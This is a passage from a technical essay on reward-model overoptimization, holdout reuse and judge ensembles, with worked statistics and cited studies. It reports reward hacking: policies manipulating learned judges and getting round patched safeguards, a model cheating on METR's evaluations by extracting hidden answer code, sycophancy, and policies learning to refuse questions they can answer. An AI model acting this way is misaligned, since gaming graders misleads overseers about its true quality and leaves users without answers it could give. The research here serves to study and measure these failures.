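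If the private votes stay in the published score, they inflate the ranking, because the score still includes the luck that helped the version get picked. If the site instead starts again with new votes after release, the published score is unbiased, and the private tests have only helped the company pick a version that voters like. That is still an advantage over providers who can test just one version, but it isn't reuse error. Singh and colleagues also say that the version on the leaderboard isn't guaranteed to be the one customers can use.

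Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time per provider. With every score public, luck would still inflate the best one, but readers could see how many versions the provider had tried and allow for that.

The paper also describes an advantage that comes from training on Arena data rather than from picking a lucky version. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set built from similar prompts. That model had learned what scores well on the leaderboard, so its gain could persist on new prompts from the same source.

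The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones. Cohere raised this with the organizers in November 2024, and the next month the organizers published a policy committing them to a consistent sampling rate. Singh and colleagues report that differences continued afterwards.

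### When selection protects the policy

In reward training, choosing checkpoints by human labels can limit overoptimization. A developer who keeps the last checkpoint, or the one the judge scores highest, may ship a policy that is much worse than an earlier one, whereas human comparisons can show at which checkpoint to stop.

Suppose the true human win rates of 20 checkpoints follow a smooth curve that rises to 58% at the tenth and falls to 50% at the twentieth. The last checkpoint is then eight points below the best. If the developer instead collects 500 comparisons for each checkpoint and picks the one with the highest score, the chosen checkpoint's true win rate is on average less than a point below the best, even with independent errors. Its reported win rate is about 61%, more than three points too high, but it is still a much better choice than the last checkpoint.

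Selection works in this example because the checkpoints differ by much more than the noise. If the true curve rose and fell by only one point, the same 10,000 comparisons would help very little, and most of the apparent gain would be luck.

The benefit also depends on what the labels measure. Developers can use human comparisons to stop a run that has begun to exploit the judge's mistakes, but not one that has begun to exploit the labellers' own tastes. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had this weakness, since users in trial comparisons preferred the new version.

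### Testing a holdout from a real training run

Hu and Tang used 600 held-out items to show how much reuse inflated scores in their loops. The equivalent test for reward training would start with a holdout of human judgements that had been used to guide a real run. Researchers would draw new prompts from the same source, have the chosen checkpoint answer them, and collect labels from the same pool of people under the same instructions. The old score minus the new one would estimate the reuse error, as in the work on ImageNet, but without the change in source that complicated those results. Relabelling the old prompts would not be enough, because the checkpoint may have been chosen partly because it happened to do well on those prompts.

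A single run would give a noisy answer. If 20 checkpoints are each scored on 500 old comparisons and the winner is scored again on 500 fresh ones, the difference between the winner's two scores has a standard deviation of about three points. If the average inflation were also three points, four runs with separate holdouts would be enough to put the estimate two standard errors above zero. If it were only 1.3 points, the researchers would need about 23 runs and 11,500 fresh comparisons. They could use finished projects if the teams had kept the chosen checkpoint and the scores used to select it.

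## Optimizing a policy against a learned judge

A team may use human labels to choose which of 20 checkpoints to keep, but between checkpoints the policy is trained only on the judge's scores. A training run can use these scores for many thousands of outputs. Every score contains some error, and optimization favours the outputs whose scores are too high.

### How optimization finds overrated outputs

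The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n, which needs no training. The policy writes n outputs for a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest judge score.

Suppose a policy writes 16 condolence letters, and the ratings people would give them have a standard deviation of one point. The judge's score is the human rating plus an independent error with the same standard deviation, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points. If the ratings and errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations, or 2.5 points, above the mean. On average, people would rate the chosen letter about 1.25 points above an average letter, and the other 1.25 points are the judge's error.

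This is the winner's curse again, applied to outputs instead of models. The judge's errors average zero over all the letters the policy writes, so an audit of randomly chosen letters would find no bias. The bias appears only among letters selected by the judge's scores.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect, but it can search further because each new batch of outputs comes from a policy that earlier scores have changed. After many updates, the policy may produce outputs that the starting policy would almost never have produced.

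### Measuring the decline

To trace this process in detail, Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs to measure validation loss and used the rest to train judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each judge, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

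The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and fell, while the judge's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy has a gold reward of zero, the curves follow these formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b how quickly the judge's mistakes erode that gain. Both depend on the judge and the optimization method. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the other formula, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

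For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 4 nats, which means picking the best of about 150 outputs. The reward falls to 17% below the peak at 8,192 outputs and loses its whole gain at about 24 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold at the very start of training.

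Larger judges had smaller values of b, so the gold reward fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold reward, but using four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. Larger policies did not exploit the judge more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between judge score and gold reward.

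A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. It had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning diverged much more than best-of-n for the same gain, and a policy can diverge in ways that affect neither the judge's score nor the gold reward. Even the usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence can be misleading. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the example of a prompt with two equally likely outputs. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

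The gold standard in this experiment was a model, so the labels had none of the disagreement found among people. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may make correlated mistakes, which would limit how well the results transfer to human ratings. Their setup also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

Newer experiments show a similar pattern when the judges are language models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold ratings throughout training for policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The ratings rise early in training and fall later. Reporting only the best checkpoint of each run would hide the fall. Each curve comes from a single run, so small differences between curves may be due to chance.

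### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using four types of Goodhart effect, from a taxonomy that Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018.

*Regressional Goodhart* is what happened with the condolence letters. The judge's score includes noise, so choosing a high score partly chooses noise, and the gold reward regresses towards the mean. With normally distributed gold rewards and independent, normally distributed errors,

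expected gold gain = judge's gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

The two variances were equal in the example, so half of the gain in the judge's score was real. Regression makes the real gain smaller than the gain in the judge's score, but the gold reward still rises whenever the judge's score does, so regression cannot explain the decline in gold reward.

*Extremal Goodhart* can make the true quality of answers fall as optimization continues. Suppose the answers in the judge's training data ran to 300 words, and longer ones were always better. The judge may learn to reward length without limit, and optimization then produces 2,000-word answers that people find tedious. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of failure, outside the range of the training data, to account for most of the decline in quality and most of the b term in their formulas.

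*Causal Goodhart* occurs when the judge rewards something that accompanies quality without causing it. If informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality, but padding an answer adds no information. In the experiment, causal Goodhart would look much like regression to the mean.

*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when the policy manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues considered the models of 2022 too weak for this and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports something close to it. Policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict earned high scores from the gold-standard judge by generating adversarial outputs. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model. This doesn't require the policies to plan any deception, since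 training reinforces whatever scores well. But the result weakens the evidence from experiments that use a model as the gold standard, because a policy that misleads its judge may mislead the gold model too.

### The same decline without a separate judge

Some methods train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which treats the policy as its own judge. The implied score of an output is

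β·log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy)

Training raises this score for the preferred output of each pair relative to the rejected one. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. Overoptimization may still occur even though the policy isn't trained against a separate judge.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. In place of a gold reward, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The smallest model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all under IPO.

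When the constraint was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about a quarter of the first pass through the data. They had seen each pair at most once by then, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain why they got worse.

The researchers found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so these results support the hump shape more than any particular formula.

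Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, and the data contain two conflicting pairs, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability, whether it splits its outputs evenly between A and B or nearly always writes C, which is in neither pair. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

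### When rare errors are very large

The damage from optimization depends on how common extreme judge errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure.

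*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how a KL penalty can fail for the same reason when the judge's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the judge's error on outputs from the starting policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above one. The standard deviation is then about 0.87 points, but one output in a billion has an error above 1,000.

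Now suppose training raises the frequency of those outputs from one in a billion to one in a thousand and keeps all other outputs in the same proportions. The average judge score rises by about 1.5 points, or 1.7 standard deviations, entirely because of the judge's error. The KL divergence is only 0.013 nats, because the policy behaves as before 99.9% of the time. With normally distributed errors, the same increase would require at least 1.5 nats, more than 100 times as much. With more extreme outputs, it would require even less than 0.013 nats. In the limit, the judge's score can rise without bound at almost no KL divergence while the true quality stays the same.

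If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty lets the true quality of the best policy rise without limit, under some further conditions, including that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is doubtful in practice. A judge biased toward long answers, for example, makes larger errors on some kinds of output than on others.

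They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores were approximately normal for one model on random text and for the other on text written by a chat model, and a third test was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that one of the reward models would score highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and reward models trained differently may behave differently.

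Best-of-n gives some protection against the rarest errors, because it can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. With n = 8,192, the one-in-a-billion outputs would appear less than once in 120,000 prompts. It doesn't protect against errors that are merely uncommon. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a family of distributions in which a parameter θ sets the weight of the tail. The expected maximum of n draws grows as (log n)^(1/θ). Ignoring constants, for n = 8,192 this is 3 for normal tails (θ = 2), 9 for exponential tails (θ = 1) and 81 for θ = 1/2. They suggest replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives more weight to large increases in probability. In their experiments, this kept the judge's score closer to the gold reward.

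### How much gain the labels can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the number of comparisons used to train the judge, M, limits the gold reward that a policy can gain within a KL budget of K nats. They model the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

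Two limits apply in this model. Moving the policy by K nats can raise its average gold reward by at most σ√(2K). The data impose the other limit, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and reveal nothing about the rest. The policy therefore cannot do better than pick the best suitable response among those 2M. If a share p of all responses would suit a given prompt, then

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

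The researchers also describe a way of choosing comparisons and scoring responses that reaches the same order of growth, even with noisy labels, so the achievable gain scales roughly as √(min{log M, K}).

They conclude that the budget K should grow only as log M. Slower growth wastes some of the labels, and faster growth risks overoptimization. Doubling the comparisons justifies raising K by about 0.7 nats, and a tenfold increase justifies about 2.3. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the developer can increase n in proportion to M. The rule doesn't give a starting level for K, because that depends on p, which is unknown for a real dataset. A team with 500 comparisons therefore cannot use it to calculate a safe n.

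The theory explains a ceiling on gold reward better than it explains a decline. The judge in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data, so its scores already account for regression to the mean and are right on average however strongly the policy optimizes them. Ordinary judges' scores are not guaranteed to stay right on average under optimization.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They then trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each judge on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, varying n up to 8,192 and recording the highest average gold reward. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the responses by judge score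 to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The table shows how well four curves fit the growth of this peak. A curve's R² is the share of the variation it accounts for.

| Judge and labels | Method | R² for √(log M) | R² for log M | R² for √M | R² for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
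| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels differed from the noiseless ones in about a third of the pairs. The results clearly favour some form of logarithmic growth over growth with M or √M, but they only weakly distinguish √(log M) from log M. With the smallest judge, the difference between those two was not statistically significant. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

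The researchers used the same 128 prompts to choose each peak by its gold reward and to report it, so the peaks are probably inflated. The inflation should be small, because neighbouring values of n often select the same responses. A larger limitation is that the gold standard was again a model and the researchers did not train a policy. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

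### The same search on every prompt

Russo and Zou's bound on the error from reusing data also shows why a judge is so much easier to exploit than a benchmark. It limits that error to σ√(2I), where I is the information that a choice carries about the random error in the scores. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a matching limit of σ√(2K) on how far a policy can raise a reward with normal-like tails, where K is the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. The same argument applies to the judge's error, with σ as the standard deviation of that error across the starting policy's outputs for one prompt.

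| Outputs per prompt | Nats spent on each prompt | Limit on added judge error | Expected error if the score is all noise | Expected error if quality and noise vary equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.9σ | 1.8σ | 1.2σ |
| 128 | 3.9 | 2.8σ | 2.6σ | 1.8σ |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 3.4σ | 3.2σ | 2.3σ |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 4.0σ | 3.8σ | 2.7σ |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.5σ | 4.3σ | 3.0σ |

The last two columns assume normal distributions. Best-of-8,192 sampling diverges from the base policy by about 8 nats on every prompt, which allows a bias of up to four standard deviations of judge error.

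Picking the best of 1,000 fixed benchmark submissions uses at most 6.9 nats, which allows an average overestimate of up to 3.7 standard deviations. This is close to the figure for the judge, but the standard deviations measure different things. The benchmark's σ is the chance error in an average over the whole test set, so it shrinks as the test set grows. The judge's σ is the error on a single output, and adding prompts does not shrink it because the search starts again on each new prompt and finds another overrated output.

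We can reach the same result by treating 500 prompts as one test. The average judge error over 500 prompts has a standard deviation of σ/√500, which looks reassuringly small. But the search spends 8 nats on each prompt, or about 4,000 in total, and

(σ/√500) × √(2 × 4,000) = 4σ

The information used grows as fast as the number of prompts, which cancels the benefit of averaging over them. By contrast, the 1,000 benchmark submissions use only 0.00014 nats per image on a test set of 50,000 images. Even the majority-vote attack, which can use up to 693 nats in total, uses at most 0.014 nats per image.

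Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n because nothing fixes the number of nats in advance. A policy that diverged by 50 nats could in principle raise the judge's error by ten standard deviations. That is an upper limit, and a policy that uses its divergence to improve will stay well below it. Mroueh shows that the judge's overestimation reduces the gain in gold reward, so the bound on the judge's score does not apply to human approval.

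### Fresh prompts do not remove the error

This can happen without anyone reusing a holdout. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the 128 test prompts were not used to train the judges, but best-of-n could still select responses that the judges overrated. A legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026) is a more direct example because it scored accuracy against known answers. The reward used in training rose, while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and it corrected only four earlier errors. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

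These failures are judge error, not reuse error, because a policy that has learned to exploit a judge will score about as well with that judge on fresh prompts. The decline in gold reward is a serious danger of reward training, but it is not evidence that reusing a holdout is more dangerous there than in classification.

The limited supply of human labels still contributes to the problem. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is a score on a finite sample. Some of a judge's errors come from the particular pairs it was trained on and would disappear with a different sample. Others, such as a preference for longer answers that most labellers share, would recur. The first kind resembles overfitting passed on from the judge to the policy, and it helps explain why more comparisons slowed the decline. Averaging several judges also targets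 these sample-specific errors. But they come from the training labels, so the policy could exploit them even if nobody had ever looked at a holdout.

An untouched holdout of preference pairs also doesn't show how far developers can safely optimize against a judge. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that two judges with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between how accurately models trained with DPO or SLiC ranked preference pairs and how often the models' own summaries won. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar gap for language-model judges. A judge that reasons better as an evaluator is not necessarily a more robust source of reward.

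### Scores that depend on exploited graders

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published an unusually clear case in June of a score that depends on how the grader treats exploits. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

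| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The 270-hour figure is therefore hard to take as a measure of ability.

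The evidence is limited because the model exploited scoring methods, such as hidden test suites, that are not learned judges. METR also did not show that training against similar graders caused the cheating, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

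Still, reuse cannot explain the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, because both figures come from the same attempts at the same tasks. New tasks with similar loopholes would leave the same gap, and METR would still have to detect the cheating and decide how to count it.

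## Whether selecting on human labels acts like training against them

The judge's scores change the policy throughout training, but developers usually use a human holdout only after a checkpoint or run is finished, to decide whether to keep it. If this difference prevents overfitting to the human labels, a team can optimize hard against a judge and still trust its holdout.

### Discarding candidates that fail

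AI alignment researchers have argued over this difference using an example like this one. Suppose 10% of a team's training ideas produce a good policy and the rest produce one with a serious hidden flaw. A test correctly classifies 90% of good policies and 90% of flawed ones. But a small change to almost any flawed policy would let it pass the test without removing the flaw.

If the team tries ideas at random and stops at the first policy that passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that this policy is good:

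(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Now suppose the training objective includes a penalty for failing the test. Training will probably find the small change that lets a flawed policy pass, so nearly every flawed policy will pass and the chance that a passing policy is good will stay near 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% also depends on the guess that training will find that change.

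Selection works in this example because the test didn't influence how the team made the candidates. But if most candidates are bad and the test is weak, the selected policy will usually still be bad. If only 1% of policies are good and good ones are twice as likely to pass, a policy that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

A real team also changes its recipe in response to a bad result, and some of those changes may help flawed policies pass without fixing the flaws. The table varies how often flawed policies pass and keeps the example's other numbers the same.

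| Flawed policies that pass | Chance that a passing policy is good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

Ordinary development lies between the top and bottom rows. The long reuse of ImageNet suggests it is often nearer the top, at least when developers make a limited number of choices on a large test set.

Another objection is that one team's ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of rejected candidates is evidence about the one that passes. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the team's policies are good and a 90% chance that none are. A policy that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being good. If one candidate was rejected before it, the chance is 10%, and if two were, it is 1.2%. A team that keeps trying will always get a pass eventually, so averaged over all cases, the policy that passes has a 10% chance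 of being good, the same as with no test.

### When training on the test is better

A published reply to the argument denies that training signals and validation signals are separate to begin with. Most training objectives already reward many things that correlate with passing the test. Bayes' rule in odds form shows what matters:

odds that a passing policy is good = odds before the test × (pass rate of good policies / pass rate of flawed ones)

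Training on the test usually lowers the ratio in brackets, but it can raise the odds that a policy is good before it is tested. If it made 60% of policies good and left the test useless, a passing policy would be good 60% of the time, compared with 50% from selection alone. If it left the test useless but the share of good policies stayed at 10%, selection would be far better, so neither approach is always better. Selection also requires five or six full training runs on average in the original example, because only 18% of candidates pass.

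Reward training depends on this overlap. Developers fit the judge to human preferences much like those in the holdout, and they train policies against the judge because they expect the policies to improve. This training also makes the holdout less informative about flaws that labellers tend to miss. If people prefer flattery, a sycophantic policy may pass more often than an honest one. If it does, the ratio is below one, and selecting on human labels makes a good outcome less likely.

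### How much pressure a few decisions can carry

Russo and Zou's bound on reuse error allows a rough comparison of selection with training. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a policy on the same 500 prompts and learns only whether each version passed. The results carry at most 20 bits (14 nats) of information, or about 0.03 nats per prompt. Best-of-8,192 sampling against a judge uses 8 nats on every prompt.

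Under the bound, the expected reuse error in this case is at most 12 points. If the team sees exact win rates, each can carry about nine bits, and the limit rises to 35 points. These are worst cases, and the earlier estimates for 20 checkpoints were only a few points. Selection does optimize against the human labels, but much less than training optimizes against the judge.

Training a judge on the holdout can leak far more information about its labels than using the holdout to select a judge. Choosing the most accurate of 20 judges on 500 preference pairs reveals at most 3 nats about the labels, which limits the expected inflation of the winner's accuracy to 5.5 points. If the team instead adds the 500 pairs to the judge's training data, the policy trains against a judge fitted to the holdout labels. Those labels alone can carry 500 bits, and the bound no longer rules out any error.

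### Which errors reach new prompts

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a policy learns from the grader that rewards it. In 814 runs, they trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The policy received a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for abstaining. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the policy on about 750 others.

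One artificial grader accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted for each training question. If a team fed a holdout's prompts and verdicts into training, the policy's score on those prompts could be inflated in the same way, and testing on new prompts would reveal the inflation.

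Errors about a whole category had a different effect. Before training, one of the policies correctly answered 12 of the training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. On questions it had never trained on, the policy had known 187 such capitals, and after training it refused to name 98% of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it still knew most of the capitals.

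To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The policy refused 31% of the capitals in the test when none of the 12 answers was rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. A few labels can therefore change a policy's behaviour on a whole category. That change would persist on fresh prompts, so it is judge error rather than reuse error, and the number of leaked bits predicts it poorly.

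### Adjusting the reward until the holdout passes

Developers can also let holdout results influence the policy through manual changes to the reward. If people complain that a policy's answers are padded, the team may add a length penalty, retrain and ask people to compare the new outputs. After many such rounds, the team has tuned the reward to this holdout, even though no human label entered the training data.

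Experiments by Yue and Vance show that a team watching only average scores could miss a policy's refusal to answer questions it knows. At its default threshold, one of their judges accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore made the judge stricter. When it accepted as many answers as the official answer key did, one policy earned nearly the same true reward as before with a third as many wrong answers. The change was an improvement by those two measures, but the policy now refused to name 42% of the former-state capitals it had known.

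Yue and Vance set this threshold by the share of answers accepted and did not tune it on a human holdout, but a team that tuned it for average quality could easily have chosen the same setting. With a holdout of 500 prompts, the team would see the loss only if the holdout contained enough questions of the affected kind and the team scored them separately.

Patching a judge in response to bad outputs can also fail because the judge may miss a tactic even when its instructions target it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes adding safeguards to the judge's instructions after early policies learned to manipulate it. Later policies got around the safeguards with a new tactic. The researchers rewrote the instructions several more times to target that tactic, but the gold-standard model still failed to detect it.

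### Two judges with the same mistakes

A second judge reveals less about a policy the more its errors match the first judge's. In the earlier condolence-letter example, half of the judge's 2.5-point gain was error. If the second judge's errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, it will report a gain of about 1.9 points, exposing only half of the error. At a correlation of 0.9, it would expose a tenth.

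Averaging judges has the same limit. Averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the error to 0.45 times that of a single judge. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.77, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.71. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using judges from different providers does not guarantee independent failures.

Early experiments with groups of judges, known as ensembles, gave encouraging results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five judges on the same data with different random seeds and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They compared three ways to combine the judges' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.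 The invented scores below, for two padded answers, show how the methods differ.

| Scores from five judges | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2.5, 3, −1 | 2.1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 3, 3, 2.5, 3, 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

In the top row, one judge penalizes the padding, and the two cautious methods lower the combined score much more than the mean does. In the bottom row, all five judges overrate the answer, so none of the methods helps.

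With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under either cautious method, with or without label noise. The plain mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single judge, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold reward.

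Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times, which produced 25 judges per size. Judges of the same size had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two judges with different pretraining chose different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time.

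Judges with the same pretraining shared errors. They overrated one another's chosen outputs, while judges with different pretraining scored those outputs much lower, so ensembles of differently pretrained judges worked better. On the summarization task, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time according to a larger judge, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a typical single judge.

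Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members rewarded the same feature. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's outputs were lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured less overoptimization with the larger judge, which was trained on the same preference data as the training judges, than with a general language model that was not trained on those data. They suggest that the two-judge experiment by Bai and colleagues understated overoptimization for a similar reason, since both of its judges came from models with the same pretraining data.

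### When judges from different families agree

Recent experiments show that shared errors also affect newer judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the large model gpt-oss-120b supplied labels for training smaller judges and later served as the held-out evaluator of the policies trained against them. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, most of the policies earned the maximum from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell.

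It failed to do so for the adversarial outputs described earlier. Those outputs came from policies whose judges had also learned from the large model's written reasoning. One of these policies beat the baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons scored by GPT-4.1, although policies built from two other starting models did less well on those comparisons. Both evaluators are OpenAI models, so this does not test evaluators from different providers.

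Ordinary accuracy checks did little to predict how well policies would do when the large model judged them. The smaller of the reasoning judges scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement with the large model. A version trained without the large model's reasoning scored 85.1, but policies trained against that version did poorly when the large model judged them.

Yue and Vance compared judges from different laboratories. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states. The two policies trained on that vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

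Errors don't always transfer so completely. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested whether exploits found against one judge also worked on a Llama judge from another family. Exploits found against two of the original judges partly worked, while those found against a third hardly worked. A second judge can therefore reveal some exploitation, but its approval is weak evidence that people would approve.

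### Why a separate sample may not help

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, explain why fitting the evaluating judge to different data from the training judge can fail as a precaution. They study decisions such as which city should receive each refugee. Analysts fit a model to past outcomes, choose the assignments it predicts will work best, and often use a model again to estimate the benefit. They found 55 papers with this kind of design in the journal *Management Science*. Of these, 53 estimated the benefit with a model, and 35 of those used the same model to choose the decisions and estimate their benefit.

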